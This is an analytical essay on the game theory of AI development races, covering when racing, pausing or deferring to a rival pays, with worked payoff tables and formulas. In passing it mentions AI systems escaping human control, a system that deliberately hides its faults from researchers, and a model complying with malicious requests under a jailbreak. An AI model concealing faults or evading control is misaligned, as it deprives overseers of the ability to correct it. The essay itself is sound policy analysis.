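# Promising to stop: commitments to defer development as a way out of an AI arms race

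## The race, the choice to stop, and the terms of the problem

A technological race is a contest to develop something new in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. Some technologies, if built badly, also harm everyone, including rivals and bystanders. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied such races mostly with advanced artificial intelligence in mind, and the accident they fear is a system that escapes human control. One proposed way out of the race is for a developer to promise to stop and let a rival finish. Whether such a promise can benefit the developer who makes it is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

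Racing is dangerous because developing AI carefully takes time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that testing, data curation and safety research use money and staff that could have gone into finishing sooner. A company that cuts this work improves its expected place in the race and worsens its competitors', which gives them a reason to cut it too. This can continue until winning is barely worth anything to the winner. The argument assumes that coming first is valuable, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield concede that it may not be, since late entrants sometimes do better by learning from the front-runner. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that "race" is the right word at all, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

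Here, a race is a contest in which each developer can finish sooner by accepting a higher chance of catastrophe. A developer's risk level is the chance that its project ends in catastrophe if the developer finishes at its current pace and with its current precautions.

### Three outcomes

The race can end in three ways, which a commenter in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion about AI safety, labelled A, B and C. In outcome A, someone builds the technology badly and everyone loses, no matter who built it. In outcome B, the rival builds it safely, and in outcome C, one's own side does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls the same three outcomes catastrophe, safe loss and safe win.

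Most people rank catastrophe worst, the rival's safe success in the middle, and their own safe success best. A convenient scale gives catastrophe a value of 0, one's own safe success a value of 1, and the rival's safe success some value b in between. Only the relative distances between these values matter, so the 0 does not mean that catastrophe is neutral. If a developer values winning at +1, losing at −1 and catastrophe at −9, losing is eight tenths of the way from catastrophe to winning, so b is 0.8. If catastrophe is −99 instead, b is 0.98. The more a developer dreads catastrophe compared with losing, the closer b is to 1.

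However, the 2019 commenter allowed that "a sufficiently cynical actor" might rank the rival's success below catastrophe. For that actor, b is negative, and the actor is worse off if the rival becomes more careful. Any argument for stepping aside in a rival's favour has to assume that the developer is not such an actor.

### One race, three games

A player's best reply is the choice that serves them best given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is a best reply to everything the other player might do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. This game has two equilibria, one with both friends at the first shop and one with both at the second. A game can have several equilibria,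 and nothing guarantees that players end up in a good one.

As an example, two evenly matched developers each choose once between racing and holding back. Each values its own safe success at 1 and its rival's at only 0.2, so they are fairly bitter rivals. If both hold back, they build with full precautions, nothing goes wrong, and each has an even chance of finishing first, which is worth 0.6, halfway between 1 and 0.2. If both race, each still has an even chance of finishing first (q = 1/2), but the winner causes a catastrophe with probability x. If only one races, it is certain to finish first, and its risk of catastrophe is y. The numbers are illustrative. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

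With x and y both at 20 percent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.16, 0.8 |
| **Race** | 0.8, 0.16 | 0.48, 0.48 |

Racing gives a developer a higher payoff than holding back, whether its rival holds back (0.8 versus 0.6) or races (0.48 versus 0.16). Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for both, so both race and get 0.48 each, although they would get 0.6 each if both held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by this order of payoffs, from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. A developer that stops while its rival races loses 0.32, and the rival has no reason to follow.

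Much of the public argument about AI assumes this table. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models states that value their own capability minus some multiple of their opponent's, so a lone pause always lowers the security of the state that pauses. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, and without one it is hard to see how stopping could ever be the better choice. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the prisoner's dilemma as the view they oppose. They argue that the winner would gain less dominance than advocates of racing expect, and that a race is more dangerous than those advocates admit. With both corrections, a state that races alone does no better than it would under mutual restraint, so racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

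Raising both risk levels to 50 percent has a similar effect in the example:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| **Race** | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3 |

This is a stag hunt, named after the story of two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, because 0.6 beats 0.5, but racing is still the best reply to racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and both developers prefer mutual restraint. A developer that stops while its rival keeps racing drops from 0.3 to 0.1. But if the rival sees the stop in time to react, the rival does better by stopping too, and both get 0.6.

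*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the level of risk at which the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Converted to the scale used here, that threshold is (1 − b)/2. It is 40 percent when b is 0.2, 10 percent when b is 0.8, and 1 percent when b is 0.98, so people who dread catastrophe far more than defeat are in a stag hunt even at modest levels of risk. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise describe the contest for superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. The distinction matters in practice because, as Askell and colleagues point out, every adjustment that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some adjustments work only for the stag hunt.

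Both tables so far give a lone racer the same risk level as two racers. That is a strong assumption, since a developer with nobody at its heels may well slow down and take the precautions it had been skipping. Let the risk level be 90 percent while both race and 10 percent once only one is left:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.18, 0.9 |
| **Race** | 0.9, 0.18 | 0.06, 0.06 |

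Now the game is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each developer's best reply is the opposite of what the other does. If its rival keeps racing, a developer triples its payoff by stopping, from 0.06 to 0.18, but the rival gets 0.9. Each would therefore rather the other stopped, and each has a motive to look as though it never will itself. The 2019 discussion reached the same point. One commenter proposed committing to stop in favour of a team slightly ahead, and the reply was that this could be worthwhile but would lead to a game of chicken over who gives way.

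*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The three tables suggest that this classification is too rigid, because they all describe one capability race, with the same players and stakes, and differ only in x and y.

They also treat the developers as equals, which real ones seldom are. A leader and a follower can face different incentives in the same race. Roussel and colleagues compare racing, at a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, with a fully safe pause. They find conditions under which the leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway, while the follower races for a small chance of overtaking. In the 2019 proposal, by contrast, the follower stops.

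### Kinds of stopping

"Holding back" in the tables lumps together several acts that differ in how long they last and in what they require of the rival.

A pause is a halt that the developer can end whenever it likes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from zero to full. A firm at speed zero keeps the capability it has and can start again at any time. They distinguish pausing from pacing, in which a firm keeps developing but no faster than safety work allows.

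A permanent stop is a halt that the developer cannot undo. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops permanently, after which it can only keep earning from what it has already built. The risk in this model comes from pushing the technology further, so it ends when the last firm stops. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a system that is already ahead of the safety research remains dangerous during a pause until the research catches up.

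Deferral means stopping one's own development and letting the rival finish. In its 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A pause is not necessarily deferral, since a follower that halts for three months defers only if the leader finishes within that time.

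A conditional commitment is a promise to stop or slow down that binds only if named rivals do the same. The heads of AI companies tend to talk in these terms. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. Both men expressed a conditional preference, but neither had committed his company to anything.

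### Commitment and common knowledge

A commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own later option to resume, so that others can rely on it. Examples include selling the computers that the project needs and signing a contract with a ruinous penalty for restarting. An announcement alone neither removes nor penalises the option to resume. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation around 1950, were interested in games without binding agreements. The three tables above describe games of this type, so talking beforehand doesn't change any of the numbers in them.

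The chicken table shows why this is a problem for deferral. If the follower announces that it has stopped and the leader believes it, the leader slows down and cuts its risk level from 90 percent to 10. But a slower leader is easier to overtake, and a safe win is worth 1 to the follower, while keeping its word is worth 0.18. The leader can work this out, so unless something keeps the follower from restarting, the leader has good reason to keep up its pace. If it does, the follower has given up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

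The leader's reasoning also depends on what each side believes about the other's beliefs. Two developers may both know that their race carries a 90 percent risk while each thinks the other believes it is safe. A fact is common knowledge only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who have each learned privately that the instructor will be late. Once one of them says so aloud, each also knows that the others know. Players in a prisoner's dilemma need very little common knowledge, because each has a dominant strategy and can identify it from its own payoffs alone. In chicken and the stag hunt, a player's best reply depends on what the rival will do, and therefore on how the rival sees the risks.

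There are three main views of what a developer in such a race should do. The first is to keep going regardless of what the rival does, because stopping alone lets the rival win and any treaty would be too easy to break. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, both argue along these lines. The second is for a follower only slightly behind to defer to the leader, who will take more care when under less pressure. The third is to stop only if the rival stops too, which is what a firm in *Racing to Ruin* prefers once the risk is high relative to the profit from going further. Advocates of these views disagree about whether a rival would slow down, carry on as before or stop as well when one developer stops. They also disagree about how much about each side's risk level must be common knowledge, whether better information about a rival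 makes a race less intense or more so, and what, if anything, could make a promise to stop believable.

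## The case for continuing whatever the rival does

People who would keep building whatever the rival does mostly agree that the technology is dangerous. They argue that the danger remains even if one developer stops, that a hostile rival's success could be almost as bad as a catastrophe, and that a race without its most careful developers would be more dangerous.

### The danger remains when one developer leaves

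In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and Amodei sees no way to persuade them to stop because the technology is so valuable and nobody can enforce an agreement.

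The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also argued that a moratorium in the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues recount the example it used. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A month earlier, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

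As before, x is the risk level while both race, y is the risk level of a developer left alone, and q is the chance of finishing first. A developer that stops gets b if the rival succeeds safely, so stopping is worth b(1 − y). A developer that keeps racing avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − x, and then gets 1 if it finishes first and b otherwise, so racing is worth (1 − x)(q + (1 − q)b).

If the rival is as dangerous alone as it is in the race, y equals x, and both expressions contain the same factor, 1 − x. The developer then only has to compare b, for stopping, with q + (1 − q)b, for racing. Racing has the higher value whenever the developer has some chance of winning and would rather win than lose. It should therefore keep racing whether the risk is 1 percent or 99 percent, no matter how much it fears catastrophe.

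### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches the same result with a model from finance. Real options theory treats the chance to invest as an option, a right to invest now or later. If the investment is irreversible and its value very uncertain, waiting is valuable because the investor may learn something that prevents an expensive mistake. Even in a winner-takes-all patent race, enough uncertainty can lead every competitor to hold back. Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up instead, although both acknowledge that the technology could end in catastrophe.

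In Tan's model, two players each hold an option to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The value of AGI, V, drifts and fluctuates at random, as share prices do in standard financial models. Deploying it costs a fixed sum, I. The probability that it is safe, π, starts at zero and rises with the time τ spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If one year of research gives an even chance of safety, two years give 75 percent and three give 87.5 percent.

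Once one player deploys, the game ends. If the system is safe, the other player gets a share S of its value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If it is unsafe, both players lose D, the cost of the disaster. Their expected payoffs are:

- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- being second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because the winner's mistake hurts a player that waited as much as it hurts the winner. A player wants to deploy when the first payoff exceeds the second, and D cancels out of that comparison. Each player would therefore rather deploy than let the other do so once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large the disaster.

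A player with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and would wait until V reached (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which does rise with D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. There, players deploy to pre-empt a rival even though deploying has negative expected value for them.

Tan gives the model only in algebra. As a numerical example, suppose deployment costs 1, the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything.

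| | Disaster costs 10 | Disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Value at which a player deploys to beat its rival** | 2 | 2 |
| **Value at which a player without a rival deploys** | 12 | 102 |
| **Value at which deployment benefits the two players combined** | 22 | 202 |

At a value of 8 and a disaster cost of 10, deploying first is worth −2 and being second is worth −5. With a disaster cost of 100, the payoffs are −47 and −50, so deploying first is still better by 3. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would by itself slow the race.

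Most real estimates of the risk are below 50 percent. Tan cites about 20 percent from both Amodei and Elon Musk, 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and a median of 5 percent in a survey of AI researchers. If the cost of deployment is negligible, a player facing a 20 percent risk is in the suicide region when catastrophe is more than four times as bad as winning is good. At a 5 percent risk, catastrophe has to be more than 19 times as bad.

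In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that refrains from a first strike keeps the status quo, worth 0, as long as its ability to retaliate deters the other side. The expected loss from war therefore counts only against striking and no longer cancels out. If π now stands for the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, the prize needed to justify a strike is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or 12 and 102 with the numbers above, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

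The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a plain-language version of the argument, says states race because they view certain defeat as worse than a probable catastrophe. Tan's equations don't need that assumption, because the players race even though defeat is much better for them than catastrophe. When the winner takes everything, a player whose rival succeeds gets 0, while a player caught in a catastrophe gets −D.

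Tan's remedies therefore change who bears the losses and who gets the gains, without changing the size of the disaster. One is to make developers post collateral that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. The penalty would have to be 2D, twice each player's loss from the disaster, to bring the race in line with the two players' combined interest, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much. The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser gets half, neither player has any reason to hurry.

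### A hostile rival

Some advocates of continuing believe defeat would be nearly as bad as catastrophe. The best-known statement of this view is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and perhaps enough to disable an enemy's nuclear forces.

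Aschenbrenner also argues that the winner could keep power forever. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might turn on them, but a dictator with obedient robots would not have that worry. Each side of a treaty would be tempted to break it and would expect the other to do the same, because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear an accident would also see that a few months' delay could leave it permanently behind. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must win.

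In the notation above, this argument assumes that b is close to 0. If b is exactly 0, stopping is worth 0 however careful the rival becomes, while racing is worth q(1 − x). Even a developer with a 10 percent chance of finishing first and a 90 percent chance of catastrophe still gets 0.01 from racing. Unlike Tan's argument, this one still holds if the rival becomes perfectly safe. But it requires the rival's victory to be terrible and permanent, since a tyranny that eventually ends is much better than extinction. Aschenbrenner admits to not knowing the Chinese leadership's intentions and allows that it might behave responsibly abroad.

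Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case more moderately. It ranks a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI among the greatest threats to a successful transition, because AI could replace the human enforcers on whom repression has always depended. Anthropic also points to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the party would have had first access to it. However, Anthropic expects the competition to continue without either side securing a final victory. If that is right, losing is less final than Aschenbrenner fears, and b is higher.

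*Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, which turns this fear into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the multiple is 1 and each state gains 10 points of capability a year. If both race, neither state's security changes, but a state that pauses alone loses 10 points of security a year. Safety work also slows capability growth, so both states do as little of it as they can, although both would be better off if both did more.

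The formula leaves out catastrophe on the grounds that domination by an opponent is an immediate threat and misaligned AI is a future one. This is a weak reason to ignore the risk, though it may describe how governments think, because in Aschenbrenner's scenario the two dangers arrive at about the same time, during a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities.

### When the careful developers leave

The remaining argument applies even to developers who aren't hostile to their rivals and don't want to win. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses it to explain why the company doesn't promise to meet strict safety standards even if competitors don't. If one developer paused to put protections in place while others pressed ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the responsible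 ones would lose their ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose a careful developer doesn't care who wins, so b is 1. Its own project has a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, its rival's has a 40 percent risk, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 30 percent if both race and 40 percent if the careful developer stops, so even a pure altruist would continue, as long as the rival's risk stays at 40 percent.

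Tan's model contains the same effect. A player who thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's gains an extra benefit from going first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals D, the loss from a disaster, times the difference in safety, so such a player has more reason to hurry the more it fears disaster. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 55 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. If D is 10, the lowest value at which the player will deploy its system falls from 1.8 to 0.9. If D is 100, it falls below zero, so the player would deploy a worthless system to keep its rival from going first.

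But any developer can believe this about itself. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and they cannot all be running the safest company. A developer that overrates its safety by five percentage points will act like one that really is five points safer.

The loss of influence is harder to put into a formula. Anthropic hopes to spread its recommendations by setting an example, solving technical problems, and working through industry groups and policy advocacy. A company at the frontier could probably do most of this better than one that has stopped. How much influence a company would lose by stopping depends on whether others would still give it access to the most advanced models.

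### If the rival becomes safer

The claim that stopping leaves the danger in place depends on the remaining developer's risk not falling when its rival leaves. Suppose a follower has a 40 percent chance of finishing first, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent while both race. The follower values its own safe success at 1, the leader's at 0.5, and disaster at 0. If the leader would be just as dangerous alone, stopping is worth 0.25 to the follower and racing is worth 0.35. But if the leader would use the extra time to cut its risk to 20 percent, stopping is worth 0.4. The follower does better by stopping once the leader's risk falls below 30 percent.

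Dropping the assumption has the same effect in Tan's model. If a player's own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, but its rival's would reach 70 percent if left alone, the loss from disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison, and the saviour premium becomes a reason to let the rival go first. The value at which the player prefers to deploy first rises from 2 to 6 when the loss from disaster is 10, and to 42 when it is 100.

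Tan gives a good reason to expect this. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, the other player could ignore the competition, weigh costs and benefits as usual and "step off the ledge". Waiting makes the technology safer in this model, so the remaining player's risk would fall. Tan nevertheless expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a fair objection to a pause that the rival can end at will, but not to one in which the rival has verifiably lost the ability to deploy. Tan also warns that monitoring can backfire near the end of a race, when a player that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

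The suicide region also supports racing "whatever the rival does" less than it seems to. In the example with a value of 8 and a disaster loss of 10, deploying first is worth −2, but if neither player deploys, neither loses anything. The game is therefore a stag hunt, in which deploying is better only for a player who expects the rival to deploy otherwise.

Roussel and colleagues show that the case for racing depends heavily on what stopping involves. In their model, a state that pauses can still win safely, so its restraint lowers the overall risk. If catastrophe would be harmful enough, the state pauses even while its rival races. A mutual race is the only stable outcome mainly when the two states are almost level and the perceived harm of catastrophe is low compared with the fear of the rival winning.

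Even advocates of continuing expect developers to take more care when they are under less pressure. Aschenbrenner thinks the difference between a two-month and a two-year lead could decide whether superintelligence goes well, and wants the leader to be able to pause for perhaps six months at a critical moment. Amodei wants democratic countries to have a lead they can "spend" on building more carefully. Anthropic warns that a close race with China would push companies in both countries to skip prudent safety measures.

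They doubt that a Chinese front-runner would use its lead this way. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest weaker safeguards against misuse. But the companies are behind and trying to catch up, so the figures are poor evidence of how those companies would behave with a comfortable lead.

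If the rival would become safer, the case for continuing depends mostly on how bad the rival's victory would be. The follower above, with its 40 percent chance of finishing first, does better by racing than by stopping if b is below about 0.29, even against a perfectly safe rival. Aschenbrenner's view of China implies a value in that range. Such a low value is much harder to justify between two American companies, and Amodei treats that contest separately, as one that industry standards and regulation can manage.

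### Third and fourth competitors

The best reply to this objection is that the leader would usually have another rival behind it. Suppose it is two months ahead of the second developer and three months ahead of the third. If the second stops, the leader can take only one extra month before the third is as close as the second was. Anthropic estimates that the best American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If the true gap is close to that minimum, an American company that deferred to another would give the leader only a few extra months, and fewer if a third American company was close behind. Tan adds that extra players don't restore deterrence, because the harm from a disaster still cancels out between every pair of them.

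This reply is strong only when other developers are close behind the top two. Anthropic hopes that tighter export controls on chips, and measures to stop Chinese labs from copying American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If that policy worked and the American leader's last close domestic rival stopped, the leader would have a year or more to spend on safety. Advocates of continuing favour this policy, but its success would weaken one of their main reasons for not deferring to a domestic competitor.

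A crowded field also reduces what a follower gives up by stopping. Suppose the follower in the example has only a 5 percent chance of finishing first, with everything else unchanged. Racing is then worth about 0.26, so stopping is better if it lowers the risk from 50 percent to below 47.5 percent. A small delay for the leader might reduce the risk that much, even with other competitors in the race.

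## The case for deferring to a rival who is slightly ahead

If the leader would become much safer once its closest rival dropped out of the race, the follower may do better by dropping out. A participant briefly made this argument in the August 2019 discussion that introduced outcomes A, B and C. The discussion opened with a post that questioned the usual comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, because nuclear deterrence depends on being able to hurt the other side, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt whoever caused it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah probably wrote the post, since he mentioned in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview recorded on 6 August, that he had recently posted such a comment.

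The commenter who labelled the outcomes thought the comparison still worked for the period before several countries had the bomb, when the first to build it stood to gain a decisive advantage. A closer parallel to AI would be the end of the Second World War if a bomb built incorrectly would have ignited the atmosphere and destroyed the world. The commenter argued that if a developer can gain a lot of speed for a little extra risk, each side will keep accepting a little more, as in a dollar auction. Without coordination, the equilibrium is for everyone to go as fast as possible, "throwing caution to the wind".

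### The dollar auction and the way out of it

In a dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid and gets nothing. Suppose one person has bid 95 cents and another 90. The lower bidder loses 90 cents by quitting, but breaks even by bidding a dollar and winning. The other bidder would then lose 95 cents by quitting, but only 5 by winning at $1.05. The same reasoning applies at every higher price, so two people can end up bidding several dollars for one. Odegaard and Zheng (2017) note that the economist Martin Shubik described the auction as "a paradigm for escalation" and that it is a favourite classroom experiment.

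In the AI version, developers bid by accepting more risk. Suppose a follower has a 40 percent chance of finishing first in a race with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and values the leader's safe success at 0.5. If cutting some safety work would raise its chance of finishing first to 60 percent, the follower gains as long as the risk of catastrophe stays below about 56 percent. The former leader would then be behind and have the same reason to cut its own safety work.

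*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models a similar problem, in which several players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology that they will use to compete with each other. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but also make the technology less powerful. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if some care much more about safety than others. When recklessness brings a large competitive advantage, players can develop the technology irresponsibly even if they fear being wiped out far more than they value winning.

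A participant in the 2019 discussion replied that a developer can also leave the race. Suppose the follower has raised its risk level to 99 percent, while the leader is slightly ahead at 98 percent. If the follower commits to not developing the technology, the leader can finish at a risk of about 1 percent. The follower then gets 0.99B + 0.01A, where B is the rival's safe success and A is catastrophe. If it races and finishes first, it gets 0.01C + 0.99A, where C is its own safe success. The participant assumed that both sides know these risks, and know that the other knows them, but do not coordinate. The participant also pointed to OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing and start assisting.

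If the follower values catastrophe at 0, its own safe success at 1, and the rival's safe success at b, then stopping is worth 0.99b and racing is worth 0.01. The follower should stop if it considers the rival's success more than about a hundredth as good as its own. This comparison is biased toward racing, because it assumes that the follower will overtake the leader if it keeps racing.

The commenter who had proposed the dollar auction conceded the point, because racers, unlike bidders, can de-escalate. A bidder who quits still has to pay and doesn't lower the winner's bid by quitting. In an AI race, the risk causes no harm until someone finishes. A follower that stops removes one dangerous project from the race and gives the leader a chance to make the other one safer.

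Bidders do sometimes quit, however. In the equilibria that Odegaard and Zheng analyse, a bidder who has fallen behind tries to catch up until the gap reaches a certain size, then gives up. The 2019 proposal instead has the follower stop while the gap is still small. Stopping then is harder for the follower, which still has a good chance of winning, but the leader is under the most pressure at that point and has the most to gain from relief.

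### When deferral pays

The 2019 example uses extreme numbers, so it is worth finding the condition for any level of risk. The follower should stop if the value of stopping, on the left below, exceeds the value of racing, on the right:

b(1 − y) > (1 − x)(q + (1 − q)b)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

b(1 − y) > q(1 − x) + (1 − q)(1 − x)b

and collecting the terms that contain b gives

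b[(1 − y) − (1 − q)(1 − x)] > q(1 − x)

If the expression in square brackets is positive, dividing by it gives the condition for deferral:

b > q(1 − x) / [(1 − y) − (1 − q)(1 − x)]

The numerator, q(1 − x), is the follower's chance of winning safely if it races, which it gives up by stopping. The denominator is the amount by which stopping raises the leader's chance of winning safely. A follower that gives up a 20 percent chance of its own safe success and adds 60 percentage points to the leader's should stop if it values the leader's success more than a third as much as its own. If the denominator is zero or negative, stopping doesn't help the leader succeed safely, and a follower with a positive b should keep racing.

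When y equals x, the denominator shrinks to q(1 − x), the same as the numerator, so the condition becomes b > 1. This matches the earlier result for a rival that would be just as dangerous alone. The whole benefit of deferral therefore comes from the leader becoming safer.

The table gives the condition for a follower with a 40 percent chance of finishing first.

| Risk while both race (x) | Leader's risk after the follower stops (y) | Own chance of safe success given up | Increase in the leader's chance of safe success | b must exceed |
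|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.4% | 98.4 points | 0.004 |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 60 points | 0.33 |
| 10% | 5% | 36% | 41 points | 0.88 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 99 percent, the follower should defer to almost anyone whose victory would be better than catastrophe. At 10 percent, it should defer only if the leader's success would be nearly as good as its own. Even if the leader then became perfectly safe, the value the follower places on the leader's success (b) would still have to exceed 0.78.

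For a follower with a b of 0.8 and the same 40 percent chance of finishing first, deferring is worthwhile if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe to more than 1.1 times what it would be in a race. If the race carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader only has to get the risk below 45 percent. If the race carries a 20 percent risk, the leader has to get it below 12 percent, and if it carries a 10 percent risk, below 1 percent.

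A follower far behind gives up less by stopping, but it usually also reduces the risk less. Suppose it has only a 10 percent chance of finishing first and barely worries the leader, so that stopping lowers the risk from 12 percent to 10. Stopping is then worthwhile only if b exceeds 0.81. A close follower gives up a better chance of winning, but it has a much stronger case for stopping if doing so cuts the risk from 50 percent to 10.

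This argument assumes that a leader with more time can use it to reduce the risk. Shah gave AI Impacts some reasons to think so. If AI develops gradually, systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail catastrophically, and developers can learn from the smaller failures. Shah also expected developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

Shah acknowledged that other researchers expect developers to patch the visible fault and release the system again. If they are right, extra months will help much less. The hardest case is a system that deliberately hides its faults. Shah thought researchers would probably catch an earlier system hiding information and investigate, but had no particular argument for this. So y could stay close to x even if the leader slowed down considerably.

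### Estimates of the risk

Most public risk estimates are closer to the last row of the table than to the first. In 2019 Shah gave an "extremely rough" 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who prioritize the long-run future, which leaves about a 10 percent chance that it would. Tan collected similar estimates, from 5 to about 20 percent. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but he gave no probability and said that his essay was not meant to convey even likelihood.

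For comparison, suppose the follower again has a 40 percent chance of finishing first and its departure would halve the risk. The last column converts the required b to a scale where winning is worth +1 and losing −1, giving the value of catastrophe at which the follower is indifferent between racing and stopping.

| Risk while both race | Leader's risk after the follower stops | b must exceed | Catastrophe must be worse than |
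|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.76 | −7.4 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.88 | −15.4 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.94 | −31.4 |

A follower that considers catastrophe ten times as bad as losing should therefore stop at a 20 percent risk but keep racing at 10 percent. If catastrophe means human extinction, though, even −31.4 is a modest figure, because losing a commercial race to another company in the same country hardly seems a thirtieth as bad as everyone dying. For such companies, deferring can be the better choice even at a 5 percent risk, provided that the leader would halve that risk.

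That proviso matters more than the differences between the estimates. If the risk is 20 percent while both race and would fall only to 19 percent, b has to exceed 0.97, which is a higher threshold than if the risk fell from 5 percent to 2.5. You can't tell from someone's estimate of the overall danger from AI how much of that danger they think a particular rival's departure would remove.

An overall estimate also differs from x because it averages over futures in which developers race to the end and futures in which they slow down, cooperate or find that safety is easy. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10 percent may put the risk of an all-out race much higher, which would strengthen the case for deferral. On the other hand, one of Shah's reasons for optimism was that developers would take care without being forced to. If that is right, the leader is safer to defer to, but it is probably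 already fairly careful, so the follower would gain less by stopping.

### Who gives way

The formula applies to both developers. If each would gain by stopping while the other continues, the result resembles a game of chicken, as the commenter who proposed the dollar auction predicted.

Suppose two evenly matched developers each value the other's safe success at 0.5. The risk is 50 percent if both race and 10 percent if only one continues. If both stop, nobody builds the technology for now, an outcome each values at 0.6. "Stop" here means giving up the project. In the earlier tables, developers that held back still built the technology, but with full precautions.

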